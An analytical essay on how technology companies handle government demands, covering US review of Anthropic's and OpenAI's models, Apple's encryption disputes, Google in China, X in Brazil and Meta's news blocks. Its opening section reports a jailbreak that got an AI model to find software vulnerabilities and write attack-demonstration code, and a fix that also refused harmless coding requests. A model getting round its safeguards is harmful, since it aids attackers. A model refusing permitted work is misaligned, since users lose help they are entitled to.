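Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the US government's new arrangements for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that companies needed permission in practice although no law required it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The arrangements were officially voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classified test of hacking ability would determine which models were covered, and agencies had until 1 August to write the details.

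A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for sale to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it.

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

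The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the flaw was grave, and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic had refused. If Sacks was right, Anthropic refused in private before the public order, and people heard about it only because he wanted to defend what the government did next.

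Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, unlike the basis for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found that the rules had to be stretched to apply.

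The administration may have been using a safety problem to punish a company it disliked. Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. But within two weeks the government had also restricted OpenAI's next model, which makes it less likely that punishment was the only motive.

### What Anthropic said and what it accepted

Anthropic complied at once but objected in public. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order "a misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted Congress to create a process for blocking unsafe models that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had published a similar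 proposal days before the letter came.

The government approved Mythos for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this work continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. In its letter lifting the controls, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are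 back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic's public statements hardly changed. On 30 June it still described the jailbreak as minor and still asked for legislation. But it changed what it supplied, and it accepted a continuing government role without the legal process it had asked for. This was a smaller concession than dropping a limit on surveillance would have been, because Anthropic had never promised to refuse government review.

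The cost of holding out was also very different. In the Pentagon dispute a court soon suspended most of the penalties, while in June Anthropic lost sales of its best model from the first evening. Even though courts can work quickly, a company that is losing sales immediately has good reason to try negotiating first.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI cooperated before the government ordered anything. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request became public on 25 June, when The Information reported what Altman had told OpenAI's staff.

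OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies the next day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman had written in his memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The public wording suggests that OpenAI was keeping officials informed, whereas the memo describes officials giving permission. Without the leak, outsiders would have thought OpenAI had accepted much less government control.

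OpenAI did complain publicly. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It described cooperating as the fastest way to a general release. The administration cleared the general release on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic turned a voluntary programme into one that companies could not safely refuse. That is plausible, since any executive could see what had just happened to Fable. But the threat of similar action can't explain why OpenAI began cooperating, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model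 under restrictions* (2026) reported that the terms were stricter than OpenAI had expected, and the threat may explain why the company accepted them.

It is impossible to tell from these two cases whether Anthropic's louder objections helped. Its model was off the market a week longer than OpenAI's general release was delayed, but Anthropic also had a reported jailbreak to fix.

### The secret framework

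The administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework around the start of August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents on 7 August and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who saw them, had hoped for more and wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In the same month, the group narrowed its request to the main documents.

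On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

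There are decent reasons to keep part of such a framework secret, since details of the hacking tests might help attackers, or help developers train models to pass. Those reasons apply much less to the framework's legal authority and the rules for choosing trusted partners, which the group had also asked about. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

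Secrecy also makes it impossible to check whether the government acted on OpenAI's objection. If OpenAI's later models come out on schedule, the government may have dropped the customer-by-customer approvals, or it may have finished them before the announcement.

### How much coverage there was

No one could have hidden the withdrawal of Fable, a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It was national news, and within six days a pollster had asked 1,023 likely voters about the export controls, according to AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026). But in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% of US adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Many people can't have been following the dispute, because they had never heard of the product.

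The framework was harder to keep in the news because reporters had no text to describe and users had lost nothing. National outlets did return to it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, when AI risk was already prominent in the news. But a temporary shutdown drew the most attention, while the rules that might govern every later release were still handled largely out of public view.

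### Why known disputes overstate resistance

Each of these disputes became known because someone had a reason to reveal it. Yahoo wanted people to know that it had fought. Anthropic had to explain why its product had disappeared, and someone at OpenAI told a reporter about Altman's memo. If a company delayed a model after a phone call from an official, neither the company nor the official would usually have a reason to tell anyone.

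The disputes that outsiders know about are a biased sample of all government demands, because a company that resists is usually more likely to attract attention than one that complies.

Suppose governments make 100 demands of technology companies. The companies resist 20 and accept 80. Half of the resisted demands become public, through statements or lawsuits, but only 5% of the accepted ones do, through leaks. Outsiders learn of 10 cases of resistance and 4 of compliance, and conclude that companies resist 71% of demands when they actually resist 20%.

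Only the ratio between the two chances of disclosure affects the size of this error:

known resisted / known accepted = (all resisted / all accepted) × (a / b)

Here a is the chance that a resisted demand becomes public, and b is the chance that an accepted one does. In the example, a / b is 10, so the ratio of resistance to compliance among known cases is ten times the true ratio. Under other assumptions, the same 14 known cases would imply very different true rates.

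| Chance of disclosure if resisted, relative to accepted (a / b) | True share of demands resisted |
|---|---|
| Equal | 71% |
| 3 times as high | 45% |
| 10 times as high | 20% |
| 30 times as high | 8% |

Nobody knows the real ratio, and collecting more publicised disputes would not reveal it. Legal secrecy can also reverse the bias. After Snowden's leak in 2013, the public had a list of companies that supplied PRISM but few details of Yahoo's fight against it. For a time, the surveillance cases therefore probably made companies look more compliant than they had been.

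Selection also affects what happens after a refusal. Companies are more likely to go public if they care strongly about the issue or expect customers and staff to reward them. Such companies would probably hold their positions longer than a typical company, with or without continued coverage. Public disputes are therefore a poor guide to how often companies give way in private.

The best remedy is to start from a list of demands rather than a list of disputes. For military AI, procurement records can provide a rough version of that list. Senator Warren's count of eight AI companies with Pentagon agreements is a start, whereas the year's news coverage was mostly about the one company that refused. But the count doesn't show how many of the eight first objected in private, or what they got by objecting.

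## Positions built into products: Apple, the FBI and the British government

A company can make quiet compliance harder by building its position into a product. Apple has done this with encryption, which scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Police with a warrant can demand the data if Apple keeps a copy of the key, but when the only keys are on the customer's devices, Apple cannot hand over readable data even if it wants to.

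Google dropped its weapons pledge by editing a web page. Apple couldn't read data protected by keys it doesn't hold unless it changed the software on its customers' phones or withdrew the encryption feature, and outsiders could notice either change.

Apple holds the encryption keys to some of the data in its storage service, iCloud, and cannot access the rest. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP), adds ten categories to the data Apple cannot access, as the company explains on a support page for British users. Apple keeps the keys to email, contacts and calendars even when ADP is on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

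| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys by default | Who holds them with ADP on |
|---|---|---|
| Phone backups, files, photos, notes | Apple | Only the user's devices |
| Saved passwords, health data | Only the user's devices | Only the user's devices |
| Email, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |

Apple can stop offering Advanced Data Protection to new users, but it can't turn the setting off for existing users, who have to do that themselves.

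Researchers can take apart the software on phones they own, so a company that secretly added a way in for every user would risk discovery. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public anyway (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

Researchers would not see special software of the kind the FBI requested in 2016, which Apple would have installed on a single phone in police custody. They also can't tell that a privacy feature is missing if Apple planned it but never launched it. In about 2018, Apple reportedly dropped a planned feature after the FBI objected to it.

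### The San Bernardino phone

On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Farook, had used. He had set a numeric passcode, and the phone's security features slowed repeated guesses and could erase everything after ten wrong ones.

On 16 February 2016 prosecutors obtained a court order telling Apple to help them unlock an iPhone. They wanted a version of the phone's operating system that would let them test passcodes quickly, according to MarTech's *Pew Survey*. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in a public letter to customers. Apple argued that the software would be a backdoor, a deliberate way around the phone's security, and could weaken protection for anyone with an iPhone.

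Apple didn't have Farook's passcode, but it could write software to make guessing it easier. Whether the phone stayed locked therefore depended on both its design and Apple's refusal to write that software.

Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Among iPhone owners, the split was 47% to 43%. Republicans and Democrats differed only slightly, whereas later polls about Anthropic found larger differences between them.

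Pew's question was fairly balanced, since it gave both sides' reasons in random order. But Pew asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, whereas the court had ordered Apple to help bypass the erase function, as WGBH (2016) pointed out. Internet polls that week strongly favoured Apple, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2016), but people choose whether to answer such polls, and Apple's admirers had more reason to do so.

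Apple's dispute with the FBI was also far better known than Anthropic's was at a similar stage. Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016) shows that 39% of 1,002 adults had heard "a lot" about the order and another 36% "a little". Only 12% had heard a lot about Anthropic's dispute the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. Apple's dispute involved a locked phone and a mass murder, which are much easier to follow than a contract clause.

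Majority support among Americans could not have been Apple's reason for holding out. The company may still have worried about its engineers, its foreign customers or the next government to ask for the same software.

### An ending without a ruling

On 21 March prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the FBI had opened it and no longer needed Apple. After six weeks of intense coverage, it was still legally unsettled whether a company must help break its own security. The judge had not ruled on either side's motion, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018). Congress questioned FBI officials about the case in March and April but passed no law on the question.

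The dispute ended because an outside vendor found a way into the phone, not because of publicity. The head of an FBI hacking unit started asking vendors for help after an internal meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He knew that one vendor was almost 90% of the way to a solution and asked it to finish that work first. It came forward with a technique on 16 March. Apple's refusal mattered mainly because it gave the vendor time to finish. If Apple had written the software in February, the FBI would have had little reason to wait.

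The Inspector General found that nobody had testified inaccurately, and found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when its director, James Comey, told Congress that it couldn't. But the Inspector General also found that poor communication had delayed the search for a way to open the phone. The head of the hacking unit said that nobody had asked for his help earlier, and he believed that a long-standing policy kept his unit's classified tools out of criminal cases.

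He also told investigators that the head of the unit responsible for the search "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could no longer go forward. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, took the report as support for its suspicion that the FBI had cared more about a legal precedent than about this phone. One official's description of another is limited evidence about the whole bureau, but the reaction does fit that suspicion, since someone who only wanted the phone opened would presumably have been pleased.

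If the government did want a precedent, neither side got what it wanted. Apple kept to its position in both what it said and what it supplied, but the case shows little about what penalties it would have accepted to do so. No court fined the company, and the FBI withdrew before a judge decided whether Apple had to comply.

### The backups Apple didn't encrypt

Police could often get an iPhone user's data more easily from iCloud backups, because Apple held a key to them. After a mass shooting in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, Apple gave investigators the gunman's backups, according to Sophos' *Apple allegedly made nice with FBI by dropping iCloud encryption plan*.

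In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had once planned to give up that key. FBI officials objected in private that they would lose their most effective way of getting evidence against suspects with iPhones. Apple had dropped the plan by the time it next discussed phone security with the FBI, the following year. *Apple Dropped Plans for End-to-End Encrypted iCloud Backups After FBI Objected* (Tsai, 2020) quotes the Reuters story, which dates the reversal to about two years earlier, or roughly 2018.

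If Apple dropped its plan to encrypt backups because the FBI objected, it made a large concession without having to change any public statement or published term. It still refused to weaken the phone, and it had not promised to encrypt backups. Apple would pass the four tests, because they compare a company's conduct only with what it has said. An outsider could detect this kind of concession only by knowing what the company had planned to build.

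The reporting is good evidence that Apple dropped the plan, but it doesn't establish why. Reuters had six unnamed sources, who all said that Apple had dropped it. According to Sophos, four had worked for the FBI and two for Apple, and only one from each still did. *Apple Abandoned Plans for Encrypted iCloud Backup after FBI Complained* (Schneier, 2020) quotes Reuters as saying that it "could not determine why exactly" Apple made the decision. FBI officials may also be inclined to credit the decision to their own persuasion.

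Cook had given an innocent explanation in an interview, saying that some customers lose their keys and expect Apple to recover their data. Apple can't do that for customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection (ADP), so it now requires them to set up a recovery contact or recovery key first. Apple may have worried about both the FBI and customers who lose their keys.

Cook also said in that interview that he expected Apple to stop holding a key eventually. It began to do so in December 2022, when it started introducing ADP, which covers backups. So if Apple made a concession to the FBI, it lasted about five years, and Apple reversed it without another public confrontation. Fading attention does not explain this well, because the San Bernardino case was no longer recent news either when Apple dropped the plan or when it revived it.

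Apple's Advanced Data Protection is optional, so Apple still holds a key to the iCloud backups of everyone who hasn't turned it on, and the FBI can still ask for those backups.

Publicity had a clearer effect on another Apple plan. In 2021 the company announced software to check people's own devices for images of child abuse. Critics objected, and Apple quietly shelved the plan in 2022, according to *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026). Critics could fight the scanning plan because Apple had announced it, but nobody outside the company could campaign to save encrypted backups without knowing Apple had planned them.

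### The British order and the leak

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to tell anyone about it. Officials gave Apple one in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, including those with Advanced Data Protection (ADP), and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable" so that officials with a warrant could read the data.

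The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February. Later that month, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. It said it was "deeply disappointed" and had never built a backdoor and never would, but it did not say why it was withdrawing the feature.

Martin thinks Apple effectively complied, while Computer Weekly wrote that it withdrew ADP "rather than comply". Both are partly right. Apple holds the keys to the backups and photos of Britons who don't have ADP, so it can decrypt them, which is the ability the government wanted. But Apple changed nothing for users elsewhere, so it had not met the demand for worldwide access.

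Apple also kept its promise not to build a backdoor, though only in a narrow sense. It stopped offering new British users the feature that would have made one necessary.

Building the position into the product had one lasting effect. Because Apple can't switch off Advanced Data Protection remotely, Britons who had turned it on before February 2025 could still use it in November 2026. Apple has said these users will have to disable it to keep using iCloud, but had not set a deadline by then.

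The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that online data should be no different. Its spokesperson added that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies", which is close to what the Pentagon said about Anthropic. The government has a fair point that ADP also protects serious criminals, but a warrant to search a house affects only that house. Apple can't know in advance whose data a judge will ask for, so to comply it has to keep keys for everybody, and hackers might steal them.

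### Washington steps in

On 25 February 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, wrote that she shared lawmakers' "grave concern" about the British order and had not known of the issue before the press reported it. President Trump compared the order to something one hears about with China. Singh and Johnson set out both statements in their first public judgment on the case, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025).

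By July, British officials were telling the Financial Times that the Home Office, the ministry responsible, would "basically" have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Her post got more than three million views.

The retreat was only partial. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users only. Two senior British government figures told the paper that the US administration was no longer pressing for the order's withdrawal. The order's date is hard to confirm because the order is secret. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, dates it to July.

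Attention probably did change this result, but it was mostly the attention of American officials. They could impose consequences on Britain for the order, and they stopped pressing once it no longer covered Americans. British users had no ally with similar power, and their government dropped only the part of its demand that American officials objected to.

### Keeping the case secret

The Home Office tried to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge from the public. In March 2025 it asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, not to list the hearing. The judges, Singh and Johnson, called a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. In April they rejected the government's request to keep Apple's name out of the case.

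By then, publicity had led the BBC and nine other media organisations, members of the US Congress, and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty to get involved. The two campaign groups filed their own claim. The messaging service WhatsApp later asked to join the case, but the tribunal refused. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal told the government and Apple in July to agree on "assumed facts" so that judges could hear arguments in public without anyone admitting that the notice existed.

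On 6 October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", with the agreement of Apple and the Home Office. Bernard Keenan, a legal scholar quoted by Computer Weekly, suggested that the two might have reached an acceptable arrangement, or that Apple might have doubted it could defeat an order limited to Britain. In January 2026, Figueiredo (2026) wrote in *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light* that the dispute had sputtered out and left other companies with little guidance.

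In February 2026 the UK's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about a notice to Apple, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records.

Apple sued again in July, but outsiders did not learn of the new claim until August. Apple had little publicity to gain and could have left things as they were, so the claim is decent evidence that its opposition did not depend on public attention. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what had changed since October.

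On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The judges then confirmed it themselves, writing that "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice while the Home Office was officially refusing to confirm or deny it.

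The judges agreed that publishing everything would damage national security, but put off deciding which details of the notice can be published. They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The two sides told the judges they would probably agree on arrangements for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public, including whether the government may use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The government could still avoid a public hearing by withdrawing the notice or settling.

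### What publicity achieved

Without the leak, Apple could still have withdrawn ADP and gone to the tribunal, much as Yahoo fought its case in secret. British customers would have seen the feature disappear, but Apple could not have told them about the notice.

The largest gain from publicity was probably the narrower order. The US government might have found out anyway, since the Post's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the government on encryption. But Gabbard said she learned of the issue from the press, and she intervened less than three weeks after the story. According to a letter from two American lawmakers, the British government eventually let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president, but not Congress. It is unknown whether it would have allowed those briefings without the leak.

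Publicity also made the November ruling possible. The judges relied on the press reports and the American statements to find that hostile actors would learn almost nothing new from official confirmation. The government's argument for secrecy would have been much stronger if the information had not become public.

Almost two years of leaks, diplomacy and litigation have not made ADP available again to new British users. The government still has most of what it wanted inside Britain, and Apple still says it hopes to restore the feature.

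Nobody outside government knows how many other companies have received such notices. The Conservative MP David Davis has called on the Home Office to tell Parliament the number, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. A company that had always kept its customers' encryption keys could have obeyed a notice without withdrawing a feature, so its customers would have seen no change to ask about.

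## When the state can block the service: Google in China, X in Brazil, Meta in Australia and Canada

Some governments threaten to cut a company off from its customers in their country, a threat the British government never made against Apple. Being blocked is much worse for a company than losing a government contract, because it loses every customer in the country instead of one, and it loses more money each day the block lasts.

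The backlash a company faces for giving in usually shrinks as attention fades, as in the threshold model. So the revenue a company has at stake in a country should be a better predictor of whether it gives in than the amount of news coverage.

Meta's Canadian revenue shows how much more a block could cost a company than compliance. Meta's annual report, as reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), lists revenue for the United States and Canada together and for the United States alone. The difference, Canada's share, was about $3.1 billion in 2023, or $8.5 million a day. Google pays Canadian news outlets C$100 million a year under the Online News Act, which is roughly US$200,000 a day. Canada has never threatened to block Facebook and Instagram, but if it had blocked them until Meta accepted the same bill, each day of refusing would have cost Meta about 40 times as much in lost revenue as a day of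 paying.

### Google leaves mainland China

In 2006 Google opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, that left out results the government had banned. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that an attack from China had breached Google's systems and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He wrote that Google was no longer willing to censor google.cn, even if that meant closing the site and the company's offices in China.

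Drummond offered to discuss running an uncensored search engine within Chinese law. Officials answered that foreign companies had to obey the law as it stood. On 22 March, after 69 days, Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site. The government's filters then removed forbidden results at the border, so people on the mainland saw little more than before, but Google no longer did the censoring.

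That summer officials objected to the automatic redirect too. Google needed them to renew its operating licence, so it replaced the redirect with a page that visitors had to click through. Officials renewed the licence in July. The concession was small, since Google still refused to censor.

Analysts at the time put China at 1% or 2% of Google's revenue, which was about $24 billion in 2009. Google was also well behind the Chinese search engine Baidu, and it could still sell advertising to Chinese exporters seeking customers abroad. It mostly gave up growth, as the number of internet users in China rose from 384 million at the end of 2009 to about 800 million by the middle of 2018.

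### The secret attempt to go back

On 1 August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google had been building a censored search app for China, called Dragonfly, since spring 2017. The app would have blacklisted websites and search terms about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. Google had not announced any change to the position it took in 2010, and coverage of that position had died down years before.

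About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter asking for more openness about Dragonfly, the company's search project for China. Google had given up Project Maven only that June, so they had good reason to think a protest could work. Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who later reported on OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command, resigned. Vice-President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project. Google's privacy specialists complained that the Dragonfly team had bypassed them, and in December The Intercept reported that engineers had lost access to data they needed for the prototype. That month, Sundar Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch search in China "right now". In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

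Google's dispute with China is the best evidence among the disputes described here that public attention can keep a company to its position. Google prepared to reverse its position while few people were paying attention, and stopped after public attention returned.

Google could never have launched the app in secret, because millions of Chinese users would have seen it. Its executives must have expected an outcry eventually. The leak made it happen while Google could still cancel the project easily and nobody in China depended on the product. The project might have failed even without the leak, since Beijing had not publicly approved it and a trade war with the United States had just begun.

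### X gives way in Brazil

Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders illegal censorship and refused to comply. On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. Brazilian law required X to have a representative in the country, so the closure gave Moraes another legal ground for acting against X. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X and threatened a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to get around the block.

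Moraes put financial pressure on X beyond the loss of advertising. He froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, and had more than R$18 million taken from X and Starlink to cover X's fines. When a technical change made X reachable again for many Brazilians on 18 September, he set a further fine of R$5 million for each day this continued.

X is privately owned and doesn't publish revenue by country. It had around 22 million users in Brazil, about 4% of its total. Outside estimates put its worldwide revenue at around $3 billion a year, so if Brazil also brought in 4% of that, the block cost X about $330,000 a day. The new fine was about $900,000 a day, nearly three times as much. A state that can seize a company's money inside its borders can evidently make defying its orders cost the company more than losing the market.

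X began to comply within three weeks of the block. By 8 October, when Moraes lifted the block after 39 days, X had met all the court's demands by blocking the accounts, naming a representative and paying R$28.6 million (about $5 million) in fines.

Musk backed down while the story was still in the news around the world, so fading attention can't explain his retreat. He had also spent weeks insulting Moraes in front of nearly 200 million followers, which should have kept him from giving way if taking a public stand makes it hard to retreat. His supporters did not visibly punish him for it, much as Snyder and Borghard would expect.

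Giving in was also fairly easy for X. It had already obeyed blocking orders in India and Turkey while objecting to them, and could do the same in Brazil. Holding out meant losing users to rivals, perhaps permanently. Bluesky, a similar service, gained more than two million users within days of the block.

### Eight days in Australia

In its disputes with Australia and Canada over paying for news, Meta itself withheld news from its service and kept the rest of its business running. Neither government blocked any part of the service.

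On 18 February 2021 Facebook (now Meta) stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. Parliament was about to pass the News Media Bargaining Code, a law to make Facebook and Google pay publishers. Facebook also took down the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services during the pandemic. It called this a mistake. Whistleblowers later told the Wall Street Journal that it was a deliberate tactic, which the company denied.

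Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. Before applying the code to a platform, the government would have to consider the platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. An arbitrator could set a price only after mediation. Facebook restored news on 26 February and signed deals with several publishers.

The Australian government and Facebook compromised when coverage was at its height, although publicity is supposed to make compromise harder. The approaching vote gave them a deadline, and the wording of the compromise let both claim a win because the government got its law and Facebook got a good chance of never being subject to it.

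Only a small share of Facebook's revenue was at stake in Australia. Mumbrella's *Facebook draws in $713m in ad revenue* gives the company's 2020 Australian advertising revenue as A$712.66 million. At that year's exchange rate, this was about US$490 million, or 0.6% of its worldwide revenue.

The dispute resumed after three years, in March 2024, when Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The government could do little about it, because if it applied the code, Meta could pull the news again. MLex's *News media bargaining incentive passes Australian parliament* (2026) reports that ministers called this a loophole.

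In August 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law that charges large platforms a levy on their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news (Stan, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026). Platforms can reduce or cancel the levy by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each A$1 paid to a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the levy, and each A$1 paid to a smaller one takes off A$2, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the total. Stan and Reuters' *Australia Passes Law To Levy Tech Giants* (2026) give the rate as 2.5%, while IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* gives a final rate of 2.75%.

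A 2.5% levy on Facebook's 2020 Australian revenue would have been about A$17.8 million. Meta could have cancelled it with as little as A$8.9 million in deals with smaller publishers. Its Australian revenue is probably much higher now, but the levy would still be small for a company of Meta's size. But Meta can no longer avoid paying by withdrawing news, so it has lost the threat it used in 2021.

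The Australian Taxation Office says that the law applies from the 2025–26 financial year, which had ended before parliament voted. In June, Meta argued that the levy would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could bring an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*).

### Forty months in Canada

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. Google threatened to remove news, then agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. Meta began blocking news on 1 August 2023 and was still doing so in early December 2026.

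Meta has lost little by blocking news in Canada. Reuters' *Meta's Canada news ban fails to dent Facebook usage* found that daily users and time spent on Facebook hardly changed in the first month. According to PYMNTS, Meta said news links made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds and had no economic value to the company. Its Canadian revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2023 to about $4.1 billion in 2025. Revenue elsewhere grew faster, so Canada's share of the total fell from 2.3% to 2.0%, but exchange rates or a weaker economy could explain that as easily as the missing news.

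Pressure on Meta was strongest at the start, when wildfires were forcing thousands of Canadians from their homes. That August, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau publicly called on Meta to let people see the news, but the company kept blocking it.

A year into Meta's news block in Canada, Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) surveyed 1,463 Canadian adults and found that only 22% knew about it. Among people who used Facebook or Instagram, 35% knew. About two thirds or more of each platform's users said they still used it to read, watch or share news. By June 2026, those shares had fallen to 41% for Facebook and 26% for Instagram, according to Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026). Anyone can check whether Meta is still blocking news, but not many people necessarily do.

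Publishers did notice Meta's news block. The researchers compared the same few weeks of 2023 and 2024 and found that Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across the five largest platforms for news. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting anywhere. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) found that national outlets lost about 64% of their engagement on Facebook and local outlets lost 85%. Some news still reached Facebook users because political groups began sharing screenshots of articles, which attracted about as much engagement as links had before.

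These studies measure engagement, not readership. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* criticised the 2024 report for omitting how news websites and apps had fared. Some of the decline might also have happened without Meta's ban, since news organisations' posts on X fell by 55% between 2023 and 2025 even though X had not banned them. But a loss of 85% within a year is too large for a general trend to explain. It fell on the businesses that the law was supposed to help, which gives the Canadian government a stronger reason to settle than Meta has.

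In January 2026 a government spokesperson told Osman and Patriquin (2026) that there was "no intention" of repealing or changing the act. Less than two weeks later, paNOW's *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news* (2026) reported that the government was still in talks with Meta. By then the United States had named the act as a trade irritant, so Meta had an ally that could threaten Canada with tariffs.

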